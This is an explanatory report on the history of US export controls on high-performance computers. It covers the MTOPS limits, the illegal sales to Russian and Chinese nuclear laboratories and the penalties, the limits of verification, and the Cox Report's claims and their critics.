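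This left officials a narrow, moving range in which to set the limit. They could set it just above the floor, to control every computer that could be controlled, or just below the ceiling, to reduce paperwork for exporters. The paper described a way to weigh these aims, which was to look for a level with many computer sales below it and many military applications above it. It warned that no such level might exist and recommended a review at least once a year.

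The government's limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 matched the start of the first cluster. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers did not fit the method, because it was less than half the study's floor. The officials whom GAO asked could neither explain the figure nor produce documents showing how the government had arrived at it. A limit that low could still have been worthwhile if it delayed military buyers' purchases or made them more expensive.

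### The dispute over the evidence

The study was done in about three months, and its survey of applications was, by its own account, incomplete. GAO reviewed the decision in 1998 and concluded that the study had no empirical evidence for calling any level of computing uncontrollable. The study said that stopping leaks would cost too much but did not estimate the cost. Its thresholds were also vague, with tracking said to become difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units.

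That vagueness makes the forecast hard to check. In 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration announced that the 1995 prediction had come true, because computers above 2,000 MTOPS were now widely available. But the 1995 study had predicted that computers of around 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by then, a much stronger claim. According to GAO, American companies exported 3,967 computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more from January 1996 to September 1997, of which 329 were above 7,000. By the study's own range, 329 machines may or may not be too many to track. The figure also excludes computers that stayed in the United States and smaller ones that a buyer could enlarge.

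GAO's other main criticism was that nobody had assessed the danger. The sponsors had asked the Stanford researchers to examine how countries of concern could use fast computers, but the researchers examined only American uses. Their lead author told GAO that the government didn't systematically collect the necessary data. The Defense Department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how other countries could use such machines to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce said this information played no part in the decision.

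GAO also pointed to the lack of foreign availability. Tier 3 countries built few machines themselves, and those were slow. American officials put India's at about 2,000 MTOPS and China's at about 2,500, though China had announced one of 13,000.

The Commerce Department rejected GAO's focus on foreign availability, calling the concept outdated and the old policy a relic of the Cold War. It argued that the spread of computers through open markets mattered more than who made them, because so many were for sale that a buyer could get one somewhere. GAO pointed out that in March 1998 Commerce had told Congress that effective controls depended on "setting control levels above foreign availability". GAO also asked for evidence that millions of such machines were in use, but Commerce supplied none.

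Much of this dispute was over what "available" means. GAO had good evidence that China could not buy a comparable new machine from an unrestricted foreign manufacturer. Commerce meant American machines that passed through dealers and second-hand markets, on which GAO had little evidence either way. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which mostly agreed with GAO, added that the United States was itself helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. The Chinese and Indian machines were based on American technology. By early 2000, civilian buyers in China and Russia could import single processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a licence, as GAO told the Senate, and the other main parts of four- and eight-processor computers were also largely uncontrolled.

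GAO's case was also limited because the National Security Council refused to show it the analyses from the final stage of the decision, so GAO could not rule out that officials had considered more than they documented. According to the record in Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), GAO's witness told senators that the agency had examined how the government decided and had not tried to work out the right limit. Its criticism of the evidence therefore does not show that the decision was wrong. Chips were improving so fast that a limit of 1,500 MTOPS could not have lasted much longer, whatever the study had found.

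Congress had meanwhile tried to make officials produce the missing analysis. The notification law of November 1997 also required the President to send Congress a report before raising the computer speed at which exporters had to give notice. The report had to cover foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security, and the new level could not take effect for six months (60 days by 2006). GAO found that the first such report, in July 1999, did not assess the effect on security. The report did acknowledge that computers in the newly released range had important military uses, such as designing aircraft and developing sensors for hunting submarines. It said these uses would have justified controls if the machines had not been so widely available.

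Availability had thus become the deciding factor. The 1995 study had described some applications at or above 20,000 MTOPS as so important that the government should strictly control their spread. In February 2000 the government raised the civilian limit to exactly 20,000, and six months later it proposed 28,000. In January 2001, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because they lacked a meaningful standard. He kept them because the 1997 law required it, but recommended that the next administration seek the law's repeal. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 to 207.

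### How clusters got round the limit

All these limits applied to a single machine, but a buyer can connect many ordinary computers by a network and divide a calculation among them. By 1995, anyone could download free software to hand out the tasks and pass messages between the computers in such a cluster. Goodman and colleagues considered most clusters uncontrollable because none of their parts was controllable.

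The export rules counted each computer in a cluster separately, because both CTP and APP exclude processors connected by a local area network. Suppose a laboratory in 1998 bought 64 computers of 500 MTOPS each. Together they had 32,000 MTOPS of raw speed, but each was far below the limit. If a manufacturer had built the same 64 processors into one machine with fast internal links, its CTP would have been about 21,700 MTOPS, three times the level at which even a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a licence.

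The two systems would not have been equally useful. Office networks of the mid-1990s carried 10 to 100 times less data than the links inside a purpose-built parallel computer, and with longer delays. According to Goodman and colleagues, some studies found that a cluster of up to about 16 workstations could match a more tightly connected machine for many applications. But clusters did poorly at problems like weather prediction, which, like weapons work on a large mesh, need a constant exchange of data. Goodman and colleagues therefore did not base their floor on clusters, though they called for a separate study of networked computers.

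This distinction became less reassuring as networks improved. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's summary, the second Stanford study found in 1998 that better connecting devices were making high performance more accessible, and that users could now solve large problems by networking smaller systems. GAO told the Senate in 2000 that an organisation could build a very powerful system from computers and network parts that needed no licence, though it would still need application software for its particular problem. In 2000 and 2001, reviews by GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, all recommended abandoning MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the institute went further than the other two, arguing that no single measure could adequately describe a computer system and that the government should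 give up this kind of control.

By 2006 clusters had become a reason to raise the limit for single machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops partly by pointing to Chinese clusters of ordinary computers on the Top500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest machines. If China could already assemble that much computing power from mass-market parts, refusing to sell it a single machine of similar speed would achieve little. The Bureau kept its controls on vector machines and on clusters with proprietary connections, which were harder to imitate.

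Another possibility was to control the connections between computers. The control list already covered equipment that linked computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but this threshold was 100 times the speed of FDDI, one of the networks that builders of clusters used in 1995. A stricter rule would have had to cover switches, interface cards and fibre-optic equipment. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, critics objected that these parts were fairly cheap and that other countries sold them too. Computer companies told congressional auditors that only some of the most advanced network technology could be controlled, because its designs were proprietary and buyers depended on the manufacturer's support.

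## How did US computers reach Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories?

In late 1996 and early 1997, American companies and their subsidiaries delivered 21 computers to Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories and one to a Chinese military university, all without the necessary licences. The rules already required licences for these buyers, so the speed limits were not the main problem. Since January 1996, however, sellers had been largely responsible for working out who their buyers were.

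### Sellers as screeners

Under the 1996 rules, an exporter calculated the computer's rating, looked into the buyer and the intended use, and decided whether to apply for a licence. An exporter that decided not to apply shipped the machine, kept a record of the end user and included the sale in a quarterly report to the Commerce Department. Officials had previously done much of this screening when they reviewed licence applications, but they now reviewed far fewer sales. GAO found that almost 96 per cent of the high-performance computers exported over two years were shipped without an individual licence, including 77 to China and 19 to India.

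Some industry and government officials thought companies didn't know enough to tell military buyers from civilian ones, particularly in China. Commerce published a guide to warning signs, and companies could ask it to research a customer they had doubts about. But it was slow to name dangerous buyers. In *Selling US Supercomputers* (1997), Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, told a House subcommittee that the government's nuclear experts had asked Commerce early in 1996 to send computer makers a list of sensitive sites in Russia and China. He said Commerce refused because its policy was not to name sites in friendly countries. Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, gave senators a different reason in June 1997, saying that publishing names could expose intelligence sources. According to Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*, Commerce had by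 then publicly identified only an Israeli university and an Indian electronics company. It named 13 more organisations on 30 June.

The quarterly reports were a weak substitute for review. GAO found that some companies listed a reseller as the end user, or gave the end use as "resale", so the government could not tell where those machines went.

Milhollin called this an honour system that rewarded exporters for not asking questions. Reinsch replied that companies had generally had little difficulty identifying military buyers. Commerce was investigating three cases, out of about 1,100 computers exported between January 1996 and March 1997. That ratio is a poor measure of the failure rate, because most of the computers went to friendly countries (only eight went to Russia, by Commerce's count) and the three cases were only those that had come to light.

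### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

The Russian sales became public in January 1997, when Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, told reporters that his ministry had bought American supercomputers and would use them to simulate nuclear explosions while it observed the test ban. A few months earlier, the White House had turned down requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell similar machines to Russian weapons laboratories.

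On about 22 September 1996, Silicon Graphics shipped four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two laboratories that design Russia's warheads. It sent memory upgrades the following January. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, the sale went through a distributor in Moscow, and the stated purpose was to model the spread of radioactive pollution in water. Silicon Graphics used the licence exception for civilian buyers.

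Each machine needed extra processors to reach the speed press accounts usually gave, about 4,400 MTOPS. As delivered, two had eight processors and two had four. If all the processors were the same, the four-processor machines were rated at no more than about 2,300 MTOPS by the CTP formula, barely above the limit for military buyers. The laboratory could also link the machines. Johnston cites a GAO estimate that the four together might reach 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000.

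Mikhailov boasted that the machines were ten times faster than anything Russia had had. The Energy Department gave Congress a lower estimate of the gain. Milhollin objected that this estimate assumed the laboratory could otherwise have linked nearly all of its desktop computers, which he thought unrealistic. He also pointed out that the Department relied on Silicon Graphics for its own weapons simulations and feared losing the company as a supplier.

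Silicon Graphics (1997) said publicly that it had relied on the buyer's statements and had believed it needed no licence. Its chief executive later said the company had been naive not to recognise the buyer, which had ordered under its official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. But the Commerce Department's 1995 directory of Russian defence sites listed the institute's product line as the development of nuclear weapons, and the institute's website described similar work. Although sellers often lacked the information to judge a buyer, Silicon Graphics could have identified this one from public sources.

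### IBM and Arzamas-16

IBM's Moscow subsidiary knew what work its customer did. *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (USIS Washington File, 1998) reprints the Justice Department's statement, which describes the sale step by step.

The subsidiary began negotiating with Arzamas-16, Russia's other main design laboratory, in early 1995, through a Russian company acting as the laboratory's agent. In February 1996 IBM applied to the Commerce Department for a licence to sell the laboratory one computer. IBM planned to ship from Germany, so it also needed permission from the German government, which refused in May.

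At about the same time, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the agent, about a network of smaller computers joined by a fast fibre-optic switch. It arranged for Arzamas-16 employees to see a similar network at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and two switches for about $1.5 million, knowing they were for the laboratory. An IBM facility in Europe sent them to a freight company in the Netherlands, and trucks took them to Arzamas-16 in early October. About two weeks later, Commerce told IBM it would not grant the original application for the time being. In November an employee of the subsidiary helped install the 16 computers, and Ofort ordered a larger one for about $600,000, which left the Netherlands in February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's announcement.

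The subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters that the machines were for oil-field research, according to court papers cited by Miller (1998). Prosecutors found no evidence that IBM's American executives knew about the shipments, Physics Today (1998) reported.

The 16 IBM computers show why a speed limit alone would not have been enough. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, put their speed at 10,000 MTOPS. If that was their combined speed, each was rated at well under 1,000 MTOPS, and an ordinary civilian buyer in Russia could have imported them freely. The sale was illegal because the subsidiary had reason to believe the laboratory would use the computers for nuclear weapons work.

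Recovering the computers was much harder than punishing the seller. IBM tried to recall them, but its reseller refused to cooperate, according to the Acronym Institute (1998), a disarmament research group. Russia then refused an American request for an inquiry. Its officials insisted that American negotiators had promised them access to supercomputers in return for signing the test-ban treaty, but the Clinton administration denied this. In September 1999 the US Energy Department announced a compromise, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. Russia moved the 16 computers, which the weapons laboratory had held for almost three years, to a civilian computing centre.

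### The Chinese cases

The US government accused one seller of concealing a Chinese buyer's identity. In February 1997 Sun Microsystems exported a server rated at about 2,700 MTOPS, which a civilian buyer in China could have received without a licence. In March a Hong Kong reseller forwarded it to China's National University of Defense Technology, which the charges call the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology. Later that month, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, a Sun subsidiary caused investigators to receive a false statement that the customer was a "China Scientific Inst." and the purpose was "city electricity". The subsidiary settled without admitting or denying the charges. Diamond reported in 1997 that the machine was in a weapons laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the settlement documents name the university as the recipient. The university's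 courses included missile and rocket technology.

Silicon Graphics had also sold a computer of about 6,000 MTOPS to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in spring 1996. The company was confident that the sale needed no licence. Milhollin disagreed, because the academy's institutes had worked on missile guidance, warhead heat shields and uranium enrichment. He also said that the academy advertised the computer as open to all major research institutes in China, so weapons designers could use it over the network. His worry was reasonable, though he offered no evidence that any had done so. Screening could not solve this problem, because the buyer was a genuine scientific centre and its users could be anywhere in the country.

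Press reports in June 1997, cited by Johnston, claimed that China had bought hundreds of American computers just below the limit and added processor boards to bring them above 2,000 MTOPS. Government agencies told GAO in 1998 that they had no evidence of illegal upgrades.

### Penalties

| Seller | Illegal exports to the laboratory or university | Case resolved | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Moscow subsidiary | October 1996 to February 1997 | July 1998 | $8.5 million criminal, $171,000 civil |
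| Silicon Graphics | September 1996 to January 1997 | 2003 | $1 million criminal, $182,000 civil |
| Sun Microsystems and two subsidiaries | February 1997 | December 2003 | $291,000 civil |

IBM's subsidiary paid about four times the value of its sales. The other penalties were small for companies of that size, and they came more than six years after the exports. The civil penalties were low partly because the law capped them at $10,000 or $11,000 per violation. Each of Sun's two Hong Kong subsidiaries paid $11,000 for its part in the Changsha sale. The parent company's share also covered charges that it had sold two servers to the Egyptian army, breached the conditions of export licences and altered a certificate that identified an end user, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003).

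All three companies also accepted limits on future dealings with particular buyers or countries. The government suspended its broader bans on exports by IBM's subsidiary, Silicon Graphics and Sun, so the bans would have applied only if a company committed another violation or breached the terms.

### The law of November 1997

Congress reacted well before any of these cases ended. In June 1997 the House voted 332 to 88 to require government approval to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. The Senate preferred to keep the existing system and have GAO study it. A compromise went into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed on 18 November despite earlier threats to veto it.

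The act returned part of the screening to the government by giving officials advance notice of Tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS and ten days to object. Commerce also had to verify each of these computers after delivery or explain to Congress why it had not. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, Reinsch told a House committee that the requirements were unrealistic, would waste the time of scarce inspectors and would help foreign competitors.

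Advance notice was the more promising of the two measures. If Silicon Graphics had been required to name its Russian customer before shipping, Energy Department officials would have recognised the name at once. Notice helps much less when a seller or reseller lies, as in the Changsha case, and not at all when the seller fails to give it. The Bureau of Export Administration later charged Silicon Graphics with exporting another computer to China in October 1998 without notice or a licence, while the investigation into its Russian sales was still under way.

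The figures support Reinsch's point about the inspectors. In the three years before GAO's review, American embassy staff made 20 post-shipment checks on computers and special teams from Washington visited another 19 sites, an average of 13 visits a year. Companies exported 171 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries in fiscal year 1997 alone, so the law required roughly 13 times as many visits.

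In January 1998 the Commerce Department proposed a cheaper method, in which buyers would report their own use of the computers. According to Johnston, the draft rules set no penalty for failing to report and provided no follow-up if the buyer later moved the computer. Milhollin compared the reporting to sending in a registration card for a blender, and manufacturers thought the rules could not be enforced abroad.

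Inspections also required the host government's consent. China refused until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to allow visits. In January of that year, a Senate subcommittee's Republican majority had complained that nobody had checked any supercomputers in China, before or after export.

### What a visit can show

An inspector can check a computer against its shipping papers and confirm that it is at the right address. This would have helped in the Changsha case, because the server was not with the customer named to investigators. It would have achieved little at Chelyabinsk-70, where the computers were where Silicon Graphics had sent them.

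Inspectors have a much harder time telling what a computer is used for. Operators can stop a weapons calculation before the inspector arrives and start a weather forecast. The hardware looks the same either way, and much of the mathematics is similar. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that concealing a computer's use was easy, and that the officials who made the visits had no specialised training in computers.

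Closer checks were possible, and export licences sometimes provided for them. Each had its own difficulty:

- **Usage logs** come from a machine that the owner controls, so inspectors would need some protection against tampering. Even honest logs, as noted earlier, don't reliably show what a program calculates.
- **Remote monitoring** would let officials watch the machine between visits. The owner would have to accept a permanent connection to a foreign government. Unless that connection also gave access to the programs and data, it would mainly show when the computer was busy.
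- **Inspection of programs** comes closest to answering the question. Experts would have to examine the software and its input data, preferably at short notice, and know enough about weapons physics to recognise a disguised calculation. A weapons laboratory could hardly agree to this without exposing its secrets.

GAO concluded that verifying a computer's use was possible but would be costly and intrusive and would need sophisticated analysis by experts. The government did very little of it. Commerce officials said they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, had made no short-notice visits, and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring to be ultimately the job of exporters, which had a commercial interest in keeping their customers happy.

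The United States could closely supervise a single machine with a cooperative owner. When the Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray for weather forecasting, the United States required round-the-clock camera surveillance of the machine and allowed only a few cleared staff to use it, according to Tech Monitor. Even the observatory's senior forecasting officer could not touch it. Supervising hundreds of machines this way would have been very expensive, and Russia and China were unlikely to allow such supervision inside their weapons laboratories.

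### The China Academy of Engineering Physics

None of the sales to China described above went to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. There was no doubt about the academy's identity or work, and the United States put it on the Entity List in 1997. Exporters have needed a licence to sell it controlled goods ever since.

In January 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the academy had nevertheless obtained chips made by American companies such as Intel and Nvidia at least a dozen times since 2020. The academy bought them from resellers in China. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* summarises the findings, which came from procurement documents and the academy's research papers. At least 34 of those papers over the previous decade mentioned using American semiconductors,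 and nuclear experts judged that at least seven of the 34 concerned maintaining nuclear weapons.

The equipment was ordinary commercial hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*, it included Intel's Xeon Gold server processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, a line made mainly for video games. In 1996 a weapons laboratory that wanted a fast computer usually had to deal with the manufacturer or its distributor, who would also install and maintain it. By 2020 it could buy the main parts from a local dealer and assemble them itself. American restrictions also cover resale to a listed buyer, but US officials have little power over a dealer in China, and the manufacturer may never learn of the sale.

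The findings are good evidence that the listing did not cut the academy off, but weaker evidence of how much it gained, since a dozen purchases could be a few workstations or a large cluster. A listed buyer may also pay more, wait longer and get no help from the manufacturer. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by promising a review of how the Bureau of Industry and Security enforced its rules, according to the committee's *McCaul on Reports China's Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech* (2023).

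More recent procurement records suggest that buying through dealers is common across the Chinese military. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that the research firm WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests for specific models of advanced chips and computing equipment. Nearly half were for two Nvidia AI chips, the A100 and A800. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reports that units working on simulating nuclear explosions were among those seeking Nvidia hardware. A tender doesn't show whether the unit received what it requested, but some blacklisted buyers do get chips. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes a purchase made in October 2026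 by a university with close ties to the Chinese military.

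## What did the Cox Report say about Chinese weapons computing, and how well did it hold up?

Christopher Cox's House select committee concluded in 1998 that China had used high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work and that American companies were selling China more of these computers every year. The committee had good evidence of the sales and of how little the government checked afterwards. It gave no direct evidence of the weapons work in the public chapter on computers.

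The House created the committee on 18 June 1998, after press reports that American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, according to *China's Technology Acquisitions*, a Congressional Research Service briefing. Cox, a California Republican, served with four other Republicans and four Democrats. The committee soon widened its inquiry to computers and machine tools. In October Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, told it about a problem with nuclear secrets, and it heard testimony on the subject on two days. All nine members approved the report on 30 December. The committee issued a classified version on 3 January 1999 and an 871-page public version on 25 May.

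### From stolen designs to imported computers

In the report's third chapter, *High Performance Computers*, the committee argued that China had stolen design information on American warheads, including the W-88, a small thermonuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on its Trident submarines. China had also promised in 1996 to stop nuclear testing, and the committee relied on the Energy Department's view that a test ban would make fast computers more useful to China than to any other country. China had almost no industry making such computers and bought most of them from the United States.

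In the report's account, the stolen secrets and the computers made each other more valuable. American test data would reduce the computing speed China needed, and computers would help its designers use stolen design information. The committee thought machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might be powerful enough to help them do so without further nuclear tests.

However, machines in that range were fast enough only for two-dimensional models, which suit designs that China had already tested. The imported computers could have helped China finish the smaller warheads it had tested between 1992 and 1996. On the committee's own figures, they could not have replaced the tests for a new warhead that China began to develop after 1996.

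In the report's overview, which CBS News' *Cox Report* reprints, the committee stated that China "requires" high-performance computers to design, model, test and maintain advanced nuclear weapons based on the stolen information. The chapter was less firm, describing computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more as useful but "not necessary to design nuclear warheads".

### The count of 603 computers

The export figures differ in the same way. According to the overview, China had virtually no high-performance computers in 1996 and over 600 American ones by the end of 1998. The chapter says that China "may have received" 603, a total the committee reached by adding four figures.

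| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 23 | Computers exported without a licence in 1996 |
| 123 | Computers exported without a licence in 1997 |
| 434 | Computers that companies told the government they meant to export from January to September 1998 |
| 23 | Computers for which the government approved licences between 1994 and 1998 |

Only the first two rows, totalling 146 machines, list completed exports. Some of the 434 planned sales may have fallen through, and an approved licence doesn't prove that a machine was delivered. Some of the licences may also date from before 1996, although the committee described 603 as the total since that year. But the count stops in September 1998 and leaves out any machine that reached China unreported through another country.

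The committee reported that 388 of the computers, or 77 per cent, were at the slow end of the range, below 4,000 MTOPS. That percentage implies a total of about 504, so it can't describe all 603. The two fastest, which the government licensed in 1998, were rated between 11,000 and 12,800 MTOPS.

Part of the increase from 23 to 434 came from ordinary business computers getting faster. The committee quoted a Defense Department description of high-performance computers as the middle of the speed scale, used for internet servers, billing, publishing and banking. Servers got faster every year while the threshold stayed at 2,000 MTOPS, so more of them would have crossed it even if no Chinese weapons laboratory had bought anything. The prices support this explanation, since the 23 licensed computers were worth about $1.2 million each on average and the 434 in the 1998 notices about $223,000.

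The committee's arithmetic was sometimes careless. It wrote that exporters had shipped nine times as many computers in one-ninth of the time, but the licences it listed for China and Hong Kong covered 60 machines over almost six years, which makes it about seven times as many. The comparison also left out the machines that had gone to China without a licence. To explain why manufacturers lobbied for looser rules, the committee estimated that 9.68 million personal computers and workstations had been sold in China in 1998, but that is the sum of its own figures for 1996, 1997 and 1998.

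### What the committee knew about the buyers

Commerce and Defense Department data showed that Chinese organisations developing missiles, spacecraft, submarines and aircraft had obtained American high-performance computers. The committee did not list nuclear weapons among these organisations' fields of work. The closest case it described involved New World Transtechnology, a Texas company that pleaded guilty in December 1996 to illegally exporting computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992. The company paid a $10,000 fine. The committee did not say what the factory made, and it may have been parts for civilian power stations.

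The Cox Report also added details about the Sun Microsystems server that went to Changsha. China's trade ministry first denied that the buyer had military connections. It later told an American embassy official that the institute named in the paperwork did not exist, and that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, which reportedly belonged to China's defence technology commission. The ministry said that Sun had known of the company's military ties and declined to help recover the machine, but the machine was back in the United States in November 1997. Because Chinese officials had given two incompatible accounts of one customer within months, the American government had little reason to trust the paperwork for the other sales.

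It had few other means of checking. The committee described the June 1998 inspection agreement as useless. China could refuse any request, a Chinese ministry would carry out the inspection, and American embassy staff could attend only by invitation. China would not allow checks on computers that had been in the country for more than six months. The agreement did not cover machines shipped before 26 June 1998, or later ones sold to civilian buyers without a licence, which made up most of the trade. By 12 November officials had completed one check and were waiting for another. The Clinton administration would not let the committee publish the full terms because China would object.

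The advance notices that Congress had required since 1997 were also weaker than they looked. According to a November 1998 Defense Department study that the committee quoted, officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. A foreign buyer could also file the notice through an American agent, who might know nothing about the computer's intended use.

Chinese scientists could also use American supercomputers without importing any. Under the "deemed export" rule, letting a foreign visitor use controlled technology inside the United States can require the same licence as sending it abroad. Commerce officials could not remember the weapons laboratories ever applying for such a licence, and the laboratories did not rate their machines in MTOPS, so they could not easily tell when they needed one. Hundreds of students and staff at five universities had access to the laboratories'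 computers, and as many as half were foreign nationals. The committee was right that the laboratories had neglected the rule, but it did not show that any visitor had run a weapons calculation.

### What it inferred about their use

In the summary of *High Performance Computers*, the committee judges that China "has been using" high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, which is the central finding. In the body of the chapter, however, it predicts that China is "almost certain to use" American machines for this purpose, based on China's need for simulation under the test ban.

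That is a reasonable inference about motive. It would be surprising if China's weapons laboratories had used no fast computers, since every other nuclear power's did. But the finding doesn't specify American machines, and the committee acknowledged "limited information on how the PRC is using HPCs for military applications". It wrote that the United States had no way to tell what a particular computer was doing, and it found it unclear how much computing speed China's weapons programme required. The classified version may contain better evidence, because the administration removed material from the public one to protect intelligence sources and criminal investigations.

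### One million MTOPS and the computers China bought

The fastest computers licensed for China had just over one-hundredth of the speed the committee considered necessary for complete three-dimensional models. Hardly any machine in the world was fast enough. According to the committee, the fastest computer then available was a 5,856-processor machine at the Livermore weapons laboratory with a top speed of 3.8 teraflops. Its rating under the CTP formula is roughly 1.2 million MTOPS.

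A group of 603 computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS each has a combined rating of more than 1.2 million MTOPS. But these computers went to many different organisations, and linked computers lose much of their speed. In 1995 a panel at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, estimated that users could soon link machines with a total of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS. After six months to a year of programming, the linked machines would perform like a single computer of 20,000 MTOPS on a limited set of problems. If the same loss applied on a larger scale, a laboratory would need 500 to 1,000 machines of 4,000 MTOPS to match a single computer of one million MTOPS. Even if China had diverted every American computer in the committee's count to its weapons programme, it would therefore still have lacked the means for such models.

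The machines were fast enough for two-dimensional work, but China had other ways to get that much speed. In 1997 it unveiled the Galaxy III, which used Western microprocessors and which the committee rated at 10,000 MTOPS. In April 1998 Los Alamos built a cluster called Avalon from 70 ordinary processors in four days, for $150,000. It was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, three times the rating of the fastest computer licensed for China. Livermore officials said that any country with enough money could link such parts to reach about 50,000 MTOPS.

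Some experts doubted that clusters were good enough. In October 1997, specialists from the main computer companies and several government agencies met to discuss how to rate computers for export. Most thought that a hostile state would need several years to write the software for a large network of workstations, and that the best computers would be about ten times faster by then. They also believed that for many problems, no amount of reprogramming would let such a network compete with a purpose-built machine. An imported computer could therefore save a Chinese laboratory time and trouble, a much smaller benefit than the overview described.

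### Recommendations, and new limits five weeks later

Four of the committee's 38 recommendations concerned computers. The committee asked for a review of the security implications of selling them to China and for a yearly threat assessment by the intelligence agencies, which would have supplied some of the analysis GAO had found missing from the 1996 decision. It also wanted the government to urge other countries that make computers to adopt similar policies.

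The most demanding recommendation was that China set up an open system of verification by 30 September 1999, in which Americans could inspect a computer and its use without notice. If China refused, the United States should lower the speed of the computers it would sell, deny licences or take other measures. The committee also asked for an independent study of whether better verification was feasible. Its own survey of the technology found that developers were working on an operating system that would run only approved programs, a sealed recorder like an aircraft's black box, and software that would stop the computer unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times. Nobody had yet shown that such devices were cheap, sensitive enough to catch most illegal use and hard for a determined owner to defeat.

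The administration raised the limits before the deadline. Clinton (1999) announced the change on 1 July, 37 days after the report was published, in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*. The new civilian limit for Tier 3, 12,300 MTOPS, took effect on 3 August (Federal Register, 1999). A civilian buyer in China could then import, without a licence, a computer almost as fast as the fastest one licensed in 1998.

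Exporters would also have to give advance notice only of computers above 6,500 MTOPS, up from 2,000, after Congress had six months to review the change. At least 388 of the 603 computers the committee counted were slower than 6,500 MTOPS, so officials would have received no advance notice of those sales under the new rule. Such notices had supplied most of the committee's evidence about 1998.

Clinton's reasons were that ordinary business computers were overtaking the limits and that European, Japanese and other Asian companies could make them too. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) added that, according to the national security agencies, no definite level of computing power separated militarily useful machines from the rest. The committee had taken a similar view of China's nuclear programme, which it thought needed computers with a broad range of speeds. It concluded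 that the United States should inspect how buyers used their computers, while the administration decided to control only the machines it could realistically keep track of. After a further review, the administration found "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*.

The computer industry was also pressing Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the administration had held back from relaxing the controls to avoid partisan attacks, while Republicans, including Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott, wrote to demand the change. Cox himself was among those who spoke of the need to help the industry.

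### The critics

John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee who had voted for the report, said on the day it was published that the members had had too little time to investigate nuclear espionage independently and had relied on a few witnesses. He warned that some of the report's statements "will not bear scrutiny". A month earlier, the American intelligence agencies had reported that they could not determine how much weapons information China had obtained. They thought the information had probably sped up China's work on future weapons, but they saw no new nuclear weapon in service as a result. These doubts concern the thefts, but they also affect the report's case about computers, because part of the supposed danger came from combining computers with stolen information.

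In December 1999 Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation published a longer critique, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), edited by Michael May, a former director of the Livermore laboratory. The critique examined what the committee had written about Chinese politics, nuclear weapons, laboratory exchanges and rockets. This Johnston is a Harvard political scientist, not the author of the 1998 paper on computer exports.

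Only a short passage, by the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky, deals with computers. He accepted that fast computers could speed up China's nuclear weapons development, but pointed out that American designers had developed the W-88 on computers much slower than those on the open market in 1999. Limiting exports would therefore not deny China the computing power to design a similar warhead.

This argument has the same weakness as Reinsch's history of the American arsenal, since the designers were free to test. Panofsky made a better argument when he discussed the stolen secrets. He said that a new "physics package", the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to develop without tests. American weapons designers agreed that no country should put an untested one into its stockpile. If they were right, even a million-MTOPS computer could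 not give China a new warhead it could trust, though computers would still help it maintain and adapt designs it had already tested.

Panofsky also doubted that stolen software would make up for the missing tests. The committee had reported that China possessed some American codes, but he wrote that the three it named were reactor engineering programs available worldwide. The secret weapons codes contained many values fitted to particular American designs. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought that no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on foreign codes, because they would be incomplete and might contain deliberate faults.

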